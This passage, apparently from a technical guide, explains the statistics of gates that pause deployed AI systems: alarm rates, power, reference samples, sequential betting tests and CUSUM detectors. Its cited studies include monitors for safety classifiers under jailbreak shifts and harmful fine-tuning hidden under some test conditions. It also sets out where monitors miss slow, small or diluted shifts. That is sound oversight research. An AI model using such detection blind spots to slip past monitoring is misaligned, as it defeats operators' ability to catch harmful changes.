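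A gate can pause a system without identifying which quantity changed, so it can also use a single test of whether anything changed. In Simes' test, the gate sorts the p-values from its m monitors and pauses if, for any k, the kth smallest is at most kα/m. Suppose α is 0.05 and two of ten monitors have p-values of 0.009, while the rest are large. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.005 and wouldn't pause the system, but Simes' test would, because the second smallest p-value is below 0.01. Some forms of dependence between the p-values invalidate Simes' test, although Hemerik says they are quite hard to find.

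### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a shift is present at 1 look in 200 and the gate has a power of 0.8. Over 20,000 looks, a shift is present at 100 and absent at 19,900. The table shows the expected number of alarms under three designs, using the normal approximation for how batch size affects power.

| Design | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0.05 | 80 | 995 | 7% |
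| Alpha 0.001, same batch size | 31 | 20 | 61% |
| Alpha 0.001, batches about 2.2 times as large | 80 | 20 | 80% |

With alpha at 0.05, the operator investigates more than 12 false alarms for every real one. That could still be worthwhile if investigations take little effort and a missed shift would do serious harm. But staff who find nothing wrong in 93% of investigations may stop taking alarms seriously, and Singh notes that engineers sometimes ignore or disable such monitors.

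A stricter alpha reduces false alarms, but on its own it cuts the power to about 31%. Larger batches restore the power but require more data or less frequent looks. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common shifts are. If a shift were present at only 1 look in 2,000, about 29% of alarms would be real even under the third design. Operators rarely know this frequency in advance, but they can begin to estimate it by recording what each investigation finds.

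A long average run length doesn't guarantee that any particular share of alarms is real. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, consider a detector that averages 10,000 observations before its first false alarm. If nothing ever changes, every alarm it raises is false.

### Error per look and error per period

An operator can also limit the chance of any false pause over a whole period. Keeping that chance at 5% over 30 daily looks requires an alpha of about 0.0017 per look. Keeping it at 5% over a full year requires about 0.00014, which gives an average run length of more than 19 years.

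A limit on false pauses must state the period it covers. A limit of 5% per month permits about 0.6 false pauses a year, while 5% per hour permits 1.2 a day. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a measure called error over patience, which divides the error by the expected length of monitoring. For example, a limit of 0.1 false alarms over an expected 1,000 looks is 0.0001 per look. Their procedures stay within the limit even if the operator sees the results before deciding when to stop monitoring.

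If looks are independent, a gate with any fixed alpha above zero will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually, so no such alpha can keep the chance of a false pause at 5% forever. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) describes how to divide a total error probability among an endless sequence of tests. For example, look number i can be tested at a level of 0.05/(i(i + 1)). These levels add up to 0.05, but they fall from 0.025 at the first look to less than one in a million at the 365th. By then the gate could detect only very large shifts, so for a permanent gate it is usually better to accept a tolerable rate of false pauses.

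*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a per-period limit to language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should receive a customer's message. One of its detectors is a CUSUM, a running total of how far each observation exceeds its normal level. The total never falls below zero, and it triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold.

The formula for independent looks doesn't apply to a running total, because each value depends heavily on the one before. The researchers instead simulated 200 streams without a shift and recorded the highest total in each. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those maxima, so that about 5% of the simulated streams would raise at least one alarm. After an alarm, the model keeps running but answers only when it meets a stricter limit on estimated risk.

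On fresh streams without a shift, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 10% across six detectors on each of two models. Saeed and colleagues call their calibration somewhat optimistic, but the average over the 12 combinations was 5.2%, close to the 5% target. Some deviation from the target is expected, since a 95th percentile estimated from 200 streams depends on only the ten or so most extreme ones.

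One proposal is to combine a CUSUM on the inputs with a test on the model's predicted answers. Each detector is allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, so even with perfect calibration, up to 10% of unshifted streams could raise an alarm. To keep the total at 5%, an operator could allow each detector 2.5%, or use simulation to calibrate the two together.

### Two rejections in a row

A gate can also wait for a second rejection before it pauses. With independent looks and alpha at 0.05, the chance that two particular looks both reject is 0.05², or 0.0025. The mean wait for a false pause is slightly more than 1/0.0025, because a pair of rejections can't begin at every look. Let L be the expected wait from a fresh start and M the expected wait just after one rejection:

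L = 1 + αM + (1 − α)L

M = 1 + (1 − α)L

Together these give L = (1 + α)/α², which is 420 looks when α = 0.05. The rule reduces false pauses from 18 a year to fewer than one.

The same formula gives the detection delay if power replaces alpha. With a power of 0.8, a gate that pauses at the first rejection takes an average of 1.25 looks to catch a shift, while one that waits for two rejections in a row takes 2.8. With a power of 0.2, the averages are 5 and 30. Requiring two rejections in a row therefore adds the most delay for small shifts, which are already hard to detect.

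The operator could reduce false pauses by a similar amount with a stricter threshold at each look. The table compares the options for the refusal gate, using exact counts and a true rate of 2% before the shift.

| Rule for pausing | Mean looks to a false pause | Mean looks to detect a rise to 3% | Mean looks to detect a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count of 30 or more, or 11 or fewer | 24 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
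| Two such counts in a row | 616 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| One count of 35 or more, or 6 or fewer | 645 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

The stricter single threshold is slightly better for the smaller rise and much faster for the larger one, because a rule that requires two rejections can't pause the system after one look, however extreme the count. Even after a day with 100 refusals, the gate would wait until the next day. An operator could combine the rules, pausing at once for an extreme count and waiting for confirmation of a moderate one, but each rule would add its own false pauses.

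Waiting for a second rejection also helps when the disturbance is brief. If one user rephrases a refused request many times in one day, the count may pass even a strict threshold, but the next day's batch will probably be normal. Waiting doesn't help if the disturbance lasts, as a school holiday might, because the next batch is then likely to be rejected too.

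## How likely is the gate to catch a real shift, and how soon?

If every look uses fresh data and has the same power, a lasting shift takes an average of 1/power looks to trigger the gate, just as a false pause takes an average of 1/α. Power depends on the size of the shift, the amount of data and α. For a yes-or-no quantity, a short formula relates all four, so an operator can check before launch whether a planned gate could catch the shifts that matter.

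### How much data a look needs

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers were harmful in the reference period, and the operator wants the gate to notice a rise to 1.5%. Reviewers check n answers from the reference period and n from the latest batch. Chance makes the difference between the two observed rates vary around the true difference, δ. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

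SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n}

Here p₁ is 0.01, p₂ is 0.015 and δ is 0.005.

With a two-sided alpha of 0.05, the test rejects when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because a normally distributed quantity strays that far from its mean 5% of the time. If the true difference is δ, the chance of crossing the threshold is

power = Φ(δ/SE − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below x. The formula leaves out the chance of rejecting in the wrong direction. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, the manual for a common statistics program, adds it, but in this example it is far below one in 1,000.

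Since Φ(0.84) is 0.80, a power of 0.8 requires δ to equal 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ² ≈ 7,750

The test would then typically compare about 78 harmful answers with 116. Lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.29 and n to about 16,850. This cuts false pauses to one-fiftieth but requires a little over twice the data.

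The size of the shift matters more, because δ is squared. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 answers per sample, but detecting a rise from 1% to 1.25% takes 27,900. Factories often have an easier problem. *Sample sizes required*, from the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, describes a manager who wants to stop the production line only if the share of defective items has clearly risen from 10% towards 20%. A sample of 102 items is enough for a one-sided alpha of 0.05 and a power of 0.9.

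Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same 2.80 standard errors to state the smallest change in behavior that a set of test questions can reliably detect. One set had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needed. It could detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time. For models that gave it 85% or 63% of the time, whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. A gate that used those requests could easily miss a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%.

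Other test statistics may have no simple power formula, but researchers can measure power by drawing samples of different sizes from data known to differ. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) did this for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test on language models' per-token uncertainty, using 80 combinations of ten models and eight datasets. The test detected a difference in 65% of 3,200 trials with 50 to 10,000 tokens per class. For some combinations, it was still unreliable at 10,000. The median gap between the two distribution functions was 0.10. The test's 5% threshold falls to that level at about 370 tokens per sample, but smaller gaps need far more tokens.

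### Better measurements instead of more data

An operator can also raise power by measuring something that the shift changes more. Chauvin and colleagues looked for prompts on which a model's output varies between two options, even when it is set to always choose the most probable token. Of 20,000 candidate prompts per model, between 105 and 1,182 met this condition. A tiny change to the model can change which output is more common on such a prompt. With five of these prompts and three new replies to each, the test could distinguish the original model from one given a single step of further training fairly well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

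Poorly chosen test conditions can hide a large change. Kaplan trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, one using only correct answers and the other using a set in which 75% of the answers were subtly harmful. When the models reasoned before answering, their shares of acceptable answers to the questions about resources and access differed by 1.2 percentage points, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30 points. A gate that tested only with reasoning on would have needed an enormous sample to detect the change, even though users with reasoning off would have been affected immediately.

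### Choosing alpha by cost

If reviewers can check only 5,000 answers per sample, a rise from 1% to 1.5% is 2.25 standard errors. The table shows the results the operator can get at different values of alpha when the test runs once a day.

| Alpha | Power at one look | False pauses a year | Mean looks to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 18 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 6.7 |

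If the chatbot gives a million answers a day, the shift adds 5,000 harmful ones daily. On average, the chatbot would give about 8,000 extra harmful answers before the gate detected the shift with alpha at 0.05, and about 33,500 with alpha at 0.001. At 0.001, about one shift in 20 would go undetected for more than 18 days.

The choice among the three values of alpha depends on the loss from a false pause, F, and the loss from a day of undetected harm, D. Assuming one such shift each year, the yearly loss is F times the number of false pauses plus D times the mean number of days to detection. Raising alpha from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 14.6 false pauses and prevents about 1.06 days of harm, so it lowers the loss only if D is more than about 14 times F. Reducing alpha from 0.01 to 0.001 avoids 3.3 false pauses but adds 4 days of harm, so it lowers the loss only if D is less than about 0.8 times F.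 Between those limits, 0.01 gives the smallest loss of the three. For example, if D is 5F, the yearly losses are 26F at 0.05, 17F at 0.01 and 34F at 0.001.

An operator who can't put a price on a day of harm may still be able to say whether it is worse than 14 false pauses. That figure depends on the assumed frequency and size of the shift. If shifts occur once in ten years, a day of harm has to be as bad as about 140 false pauses to justify an alpha of 0.05. If the harmful rate jumps to 2% once a year, a day of harm has to be as bad as nearly 300, because even at an alpha of 0.01 the gate would catch the jump on the first day 94% of the time. The calculation also assumes that a pause ends the harm, and that a higher rate of harmful answers is what the operator needs to prevent.

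### The limit set by the reference sample

The figures in the table are for a gate that draws two new samples every day, which is possible when it compares two versions of a model on live traffic. Many gates instead compare every batch with one stored reference sample. If that sample happens to contain too many harmful answers, every later look is less sensitive. With a stored sample of 5,000 answers and alpha at 0.05, the chance of detection on the first day is still 61% on average, but the mean wait rises from 1.6 looks to about 2.4.

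Larger batches can't remove the sampling error in the reference. With only 3,000 reference answers, the power to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% stays below 0.8 however many new answers the reviewers check. A formula in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) shows the same limit for the population stability index (PSI). When nothing has changed, PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, where n is the size of the reference sample and m is the size of the batch. That multiplier stays below n however large m gets.

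Ignoring the error in the reference also causes false pauses. Ba calculates that treating the reference as exact raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31.5% when there are five categories and the two samples are the same size.

A large reference sample, by contrast, saves work every day, and the operator has to collect it only once. NIST's formula applies when the old rate is known precisely, and with the chatbot's figures it gives a batch of about 3,540 answers instead of 7,750.

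### Frequent looks or larger batches

A gate can test small batches often or larger batches less often. Suppose reviewers check 5,000 answers a day from each of two versions, and the operator will accept 3.65 false pauses a year. The gate can test each day's answers with alpha at 0.01, or each week's answers together with alpha at 0.07. The table gives the mean delay for a shift that starts at the beginning of a week.

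| Harmful rate after the shift | Daily looks | Weekly looks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 days | 7 days |
| 1.5% | 2.7 days | 7 days |
| 1.2% | 19 days | 9 days |

A daily gate catches large shifts much sooner, because a weekly gate can't flag them before the week ends. The weekly gate catches the smallest shift sooner despite this wait. A review, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), similarly advises that small windows of data suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

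*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also found that larger windows generally improved detection in experiments on remote-sensing images, but took longer to fill and process. One test, however, detected the shift consistently even with the smallest window, so larger ones would only have delayed the alarm.

A shift rarely begins exactly when a batch does. If the chatbot's harmful rate rises to 1.5% at noon, the rate for the whole day is only 1.25%. The daily gate with alpha at 0.05 then has a 22% chance of pausing that night, compared with 61% if the rate had been 1.5% all day.

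### When only part of the traffic shifts

The same dilution occurs when a shift affects only some users. Suppose an update makes the chatbot worse in one language, and the rate of harmful answers in that language rises from 1% to 6%. If a fraction f of the traffic is in that language, the overall rate rises by only 5f percentage points. The sample needed to detect a change is roughly proportional to one over the square of its size, so here it grows as 1/f².

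| Share of traffic affected | Overall rate after the shift | Answers needed per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 210 |
| 50% | 3.5% | 550 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 7,750 |
| 1% | 1.05% | 637,000 |

These figures again use an alpha of 0.05 and a power of 0.8. The required sample at first grows more slowly than 1/f², because a lower overall rate also varies less by chance. As f falls from 10% to 1%, the sample grows 82-fold, close to the 100-fold increase expected from 1/f².

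Testing each language separately can reduce the number of answers the gate needs. With ten equally common languages and a Bonferroni correction, which reduces alpha to 0.005 for each test, the gate needs about 350 answers per language, or 3,500 per sample. That is less than half of what the overall test needs. However, the operator has to guess the right grouping in advance, and the advantage disappears if the shift affects one customer in each language.

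Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, planted artificial changes in a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. Separate KS tests on each column were useless there because columns that resembled ID numbers triggered alarms everywhere, whether or not the data had changed. A version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) designed for large datasets had a true-positive rate of 80.4% on strong changes and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. It could not reliably detect weak changes, which altered the outcome in fewer than 0.6% of rows.

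Averaging several measurements can hide a shift too. In Kaplan's preliminary experiment, a score that combined seven kinds of behavior did not move after harmful training, although two of the seven had clearly changed.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes that the operator state in advance the smallest change the test must detect and the smallest group in which it must detect it. Many tests set both limits at zero, which treats every difference as important even though the tests have little power to find small ones. Once the limits are stated, the operator can calculate whether the batch is large enough to detect a change of that size in a group of that size.

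### What zero harmful outputs can rule out

A batch may contain no examples of a very rare harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The approximation works well when n is above 30.

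If reviewers find nothing harmful in 5,000 answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be 0.06%. At that rate, a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would give 600 harmful ones.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests before release. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of test prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of a clean result, meaning no harmful responses. But on a test of 520 prompts, the size of the common AdvBench collection, a model with a harmful rate of 0.1% would get a clean result 59% of the time and a model with a rate of 0.05% would get one 77% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. For a clean result to be ten times as likely from the better model, the test would need about 4,600 prompts, or about 460,000 if the two rates were 0.001% and 0.0005%.

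Kaur also shows that a clean result isn't always weak evidence. For deciding between harmful-output rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. Below a rate of about 0.13%, the single harmful output is stronger evidence.

A two-sample gate reacts slowly to such rare events. Suppose neither the reference sample nor the usual batch of 5,000 contains any instructions for making a weapon, and then they begin to appear. If nothing had changed, each event would be equally likely to fall in either sample, so the two-sided p-value for k events in the batch and none in the reference is about 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. The gate wouldn't pause the system until the batch contained six events with alpha at 0.05, or 11 with alpha at 0.001. If even one event is unacceptable, the operator should add a rule that pauses the system after a single confirmed case.

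### Slow drift and a moving reference

Pullu and colleagues distinguish a fixed reference sample from a moving one, which the operator keeps replacing with recent data. A moving reference prevents old, harmless changes from causing alarms forever, but it can make a gate almost unable to detect slow drift.

Suppose a model wrongly refuses 8% of legitimate requests, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. Each week the gate compares 5,000 new requests with 5,000 from the week before, using a significance level of 0.05. The weekly change is only 0.18 standard errors, so the gate pauses deployment in 5.4% of weekly tests, compared with 5% for an unchanged system. Over a year the rate of wrong refusals rises from 8% to 13.2%, but the gate raises about 2.8 alarms on average, compared with 2.6 if the rate had stayed at 8%.

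With the original sample as a fixed reference, the difference grows every week. The test's power reaches 43% after ten weeks and passes 80% after 16, when the rate is 9.6%.

*Q-TRACE* (2026), which monitors a system that uses quantum physics to exchange secret keys, compares new data with both a fixed reference and a moving one. The moving comparison measures only the change between neighboring blocks of data, so it can miss an attack that builds up slowly enough. The fixed comparison catches the attack eventually. Operators of AI systems could also use both. If they have to replace the reference sample, they could at least compare each new one with the original first, to check how much the data has changed in total.

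### An experiment on safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a gate-like monitor on four safety classifiers, which score how likely a prompt is to be unsafe. Two were small and two had 8 or 9 billion parameters. The five kinds of shift were paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in mixed languages, harmful requests embedded in long texts, real jailbreaks, and prompts with machine-optimized endings. Each classifier was tested on each shift with 20 random repetitions at each of two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs.

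In each run, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 shifted ones. The monitor used the KS statistic to compare the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest statistic in each, and used the 97th percentile of those values.

In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a paired stream without a shift. In the other 106 runs it raised a false alarm, either before the shift began (68 runs) or on the paired stream (45 runs), with seven runs in both groups. All 800 shifted streams eventually caused an alarm, so the 86.8% mostly reflects how well the threshold prevented false alarms.

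The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The change was large enough for the monitor to react before its window had filled with new data. Average delays ranged from 23.5 to 93.9 prompts, depending on the combination of classifier and shift. The delay for Llama Guard, one of the large classifiers, was the longest for mixed languages but among the shortest for optimized endings, so an operator can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier applies to another.

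These delays are probably much shorter than an operator should expect from ordinary drift. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so a working classifier should give them very different scores. The shift also affected every prompt from the moment it began. The software cut off the long prompts after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two-thirds of them. The monitor detected the unusual wrapping, whether or not it contained anything dangerous.

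Leong also simulated weaker shifts with artificial scores. With a window of 100, the KS monitor detected the shift in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of prompts were shifted, and at 20% it took about 365 prompts. A CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small excesses, detected a shift in only 4% of prompts after about 930 prompts. When 12% of prompts were shifted, the CUSUM took 88 prompts, while the KS monitor took 1,421 and detected only 55% of the shifts. The simulation started each detector exactly when the shift began, which an operator couldn't do, but it supports the idea that a running total is better for detecting small, lasting shifts.

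A theorem in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) gives an upper bound on the delay for another detector that accumulates evidence. As the shift gets smaller, the bound grows roughly as one over the square of the shift's size. The bound holds only if the reference sample is large enough, and the required sample size grows in much the same way.

A larger reference also clearly improved detection in Leong's tests. When the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 30%, the KS monitor with 100 reference scores detected the shift in 13 of 30 streams. With 500 reference scores and a threshold recalculated by the same rule, it detected the shift in all 30. The tests covered only one classifier and one kind of shift, and some streams reused the same scores, but the improvement is what we would expect from the standard error.

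The threshold was less dependable. It was based on only 50 streams, and the measured false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the four classifiers. These rates aren't independent estimates, because one of the calibration streams contained the same prompts as the paired quiet streams. Leong didn't test whether noise in the thresholds explained the range.

The quiet streams also came from a single collection of harmless prompts. When Leong added ordinary conversations, code and creative writing for one classifier, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing caused most of the increase, because even harmless pieces had unusual scores. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%, but it takes a larger shift to cross a higher threshold, so delays would probably be longer on mixed traffic than on the uniform traffic where they were measured.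 It is unclear how the CUSUM behaves on mixed traffic, because its false-alarm rate was 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the conflict.

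## What changes when the gate checks the same growing data again and again?

A gate that tests each day's batch separately discards the evidence from earlier days, which is one reason small, lasting shifts take so long to detect. The operator could instead pool the data, so that Friday's test uses every request since Monday. Power then grows with each test, but so does the overall chance of a false pause, and using the same alpha for every test no longer keeps that chance below alpha.

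### The cost of repeated looks

Suppose the distribution has not shifted and the gate runs a two-sided test, with alpha at 0.05, after each of several equal additions to the data. Course notes from the University of Washington (2023) give the chance that at least one test rejects. The last column gives that chance for independent tests, which an operator gets by using a fresh batch each time.

| Number of looks | Growing data | Fresh batches |
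|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

For longer series, the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites a 1969 paper by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, who found that the chance of a false alarm was 37.4% after 100 looks and 53.0% after 1,000. If the looks never end, the chance reaches 100%, because the observed difference, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

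Testing pooled data repeatedly is less likely to raise a false alarm than testing the same number of fresh batches, because successive tests share most of their data. But the shared data make a false alarm more likely to persist. If the tenth test rejects by chance, the eleventh has about a 72% chance of rejecting too, compared with 5% for a fresh batch. Waiting for two rejections in a row therefore gives much less protection with pooled data than with fresh batches.

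Medical researchers met this problem early, because they want to stop a trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the total false-positive rate at 5%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives 1.58% for five looks. It also describes a rule by O'Brien and Fleming that requires overwhelming evidence at the first look and has a threshold of 4.17% at the fifth. All these thresholds depend on a planned number of looks, which is harder to set for a gate that may run for years than for a trial with a fixed end.

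An operator could divide the 5% among an endless series of looks, but this wastes power because it ignores the overlap in data between looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and recalculated a lower bound on that rate as the tosses came in. The standard bound, designed to be wrong 10% of the time at a single look, soon had an error rate above 10% under continuous monitoring. A bound based on betting kept its error rate below 10% and was tighter at every sample size than one that divided the 10% among the looks.

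### Betting that something has changed

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the operator checks the data. One way to build such a test is to bet against the null hypothesis that the distribution has not changed. If that hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so a large profit is evidence of a shift.

Suppose that at each step the gate takes one new reply and one unused reply from the reference period and records which is ruder, with a coin toss to settle ties. If nothing has changed, the new reply is ruder half the time. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and always stakes 20% of its current wealth on the new reply being ruder. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. After n steps with w wins,

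wealth = 1.2ʷ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ʷ

The average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, so when nothing has changed the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then gives

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that a gambler making a series of fair bets has at most a one-half chance of ever doubling their money.

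To see why, suppose the gate stops betting when its wealth reaches 20. If the chance of getting there were more than 5%, the expected final wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is the starting wealth. The gate would then profit on average from fair bets just by choosing when to stop, which is impossible when wealth can never go below zero.

If a shift makes the new reply ruder 60% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.0201, per step. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the wealth takes about 150 steps to reach 20. An operator who wants a limit of 0.1% instead of 5% has to wait for a wealth of 1,000, which takes about 340 steps.

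A single one-sided test on about 150 pairs, with alpha at 0.05, would detect this shift 80% of the time. After the same number of pairs, the betting gate has paused in only a little over 60% of cases. But it can stop early when the shift is large. If the new reply were ruder 80% of the time, the gate would need only about 30 steps.

Staking 20% is ideal when the new reply is ruder 60% of the time, but too much for a smaller shift. If the new reply is ruder 55% of the time, the losses cancel the gains and the wealth doesn't grow. With a 10% stake, it would reach 20 in about 600 steps. The gate can hedge by splitting its wealth among several stakes, or between bets on ruder and on politer replies. Splitting it in two adds only about 35 steps to the delay in the original example. The gate can also adjust its stake as the data arrive, as the method in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*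 (2021) does, provided each bet is fixed before its outcome is known.

The threshold of 1/α is slightly cautious. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as quite tight in practice. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that operators who commit to a final check can use a lower threshold, but may lose the guarantee if they continue checking after it.

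### Conformal test martingales

The rudeness gate uses up one reference reply per step, so 10,000 stored replies would soon run out. A conformal test martingale avoids this by comparing each observation with all the earlier ones. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like wealth in a fair game.) Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes the method, which has four steps:

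1. Give every observation a score for how strange it is, such as the error in a model's prediction.
2. When observation number n arrives, compute p = (a + θb)/n. Here a is the number of observations so far with a higher score, b is the number with the same score, including the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the wealth by f(p), where f is a function that is never negative and averages 1 between 0 and 1.
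4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

If the new observation is the third strangest of 100, p is between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as the observations are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank. The p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the bets fair. Many real streams aren't exchangeable even when nothing important has changed. After a shift, new observations tend to look strange, so p tends to be small and betting with the function f(p) = 1.5 − p tends to increase the wealth. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, while 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

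The bets may depend on earlier p-values but not on the observations themselves. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that if the martingale had to be fair to someone who could see all the data, its wealth could never change, so the test would have no power.

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tested the method on models that predict wine quality ratings. They trained each model on 1,000 white wines, ran the martingale on another 1,000 white wines, and then switched to red. They repeated this 1,000 times, raising the alarm when the martingale's wealth reached 100. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the signed prediction error as the score, the median alarm came after 70 red wines. With another kind of model and the absolute error, the median was 720, and at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm. With a score that ignored quality and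 measured only the distance to the most similar training wine, the median was 29.

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any of these scores, but how quickly the method detects a shift depends heavily on which score is used. If the method doesn't detect a shift early, it may miss it. In some runs the wealth stopped growing partway through the red wines, because by then they made up much of the data that the martingale compared each new wine with.

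### The effect of a long quiet period

When nothing has changed, the expected wealth stays at 1, but the typical wealth shrinks. In the rudeness example, one win and one loss together multiply the wealth by 0.96, and a few very lucky streams keep the average at 1. After 1,000 steps without a shift, the typical wealth is little more than a billionth. If the shift to 60% begins then, the gate needs about 1,160 steps to reach 20, instead of the 150 it would need if the shift were there from the start, because each step before the shift adds about one step to the delay.

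In Vovk and colleagues' simulations, the median wealth after a million quiet steps was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. If a program stores the wealth as an ordinary decimal number, the wealth reaches the smallest value the computer can represent before the 200,000th step, so the program should store the logarithm of the wealth or rescale the wealth regularly.

A CUSUM solves the problem by not carrying losses forward. If r is the factor by which the latest bet multiplies the wealth, the new value is

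CUSUM = r × max(previous CUSUM, 1)

Whenever the value falls below 1, the next bet starts again from 1. On a logarithmic scale, this is the running total described earlier. The related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds 1 before every bet:

SR = r × (previous SR + 1)

Both procedures keep adding money that the gate did not win by betting, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and a false alarm will almost certainly come eventually. They instead guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the average number of steps before a false alarm. In the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, the gate adds 1 at each step. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the expected value equals the number of steps. The value is at least the threshold c when the alarm sounds, so the average wait is at least c steps. The CUSUM is never larger than the Shiryaev-Roberts value, so its average wait is also at least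 c steps. *E-detectors* (2022) extends this argument to a broad class of procedures, which it names e-detectors.

The next table compares the rules for the rudeness gate, with a shift from 50% to 60%. A standard approximation gives the CUSUM figures.

| Rule for pausing | False pauses when nothing changes | Mean delay, shift at the start | Mean delay, shift after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth reaches 20 | At most 5% chance of ever having one | 150 steps | 1,160 steps |
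| Wealth reaches 1,000 | At most 0.1% chance of ever having one | 340 steps | 1,360 steps |
| CUSUM reaches 20 | One every 1,000 steps or so | 110 steps | 110 steps |
| CUSUM reaches 1,000 | One every 60,000 steps or so | 310 steps | 310 steps |

The guaranteed average run lengths for the CUSUM are only 20 and 1,000 steps. The guarantee is so conservative that an operator who relies on it will set the threshold far too high and detect shifts later than necessary. Choosing the threshold by simulation is better.

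### Which limit suits a gate?

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits a one-time decision, such as whether to stop the canary release of one candidate. The test starts with its full wealth, the release ends within days, and a false alarm could lead the operator to discard a good version.

For a system that restarts after each pause, the average run length is usually the better choice. Each restart would give a simple betting gate a new 5% chance of a false pause, so the total chance over several years could be much higher than 5%. If the gate didn't restart its bets, it would react more slowly every month. Vovk shows that when the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure restarts after every alarm, at most 1/c of the steps produce false alarms in the long run.

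A long average run length does not rule out early false alarms, however. If a gate pauses at the first look half the time and at the 1,999th look the other half, its average run length is 1,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on false alarms within a fixed time. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, note that e-detectors already limit the chance of a false alarm within m steps to at most m/c. With c at 1,000, that is at most 3% in the first 30 steps.

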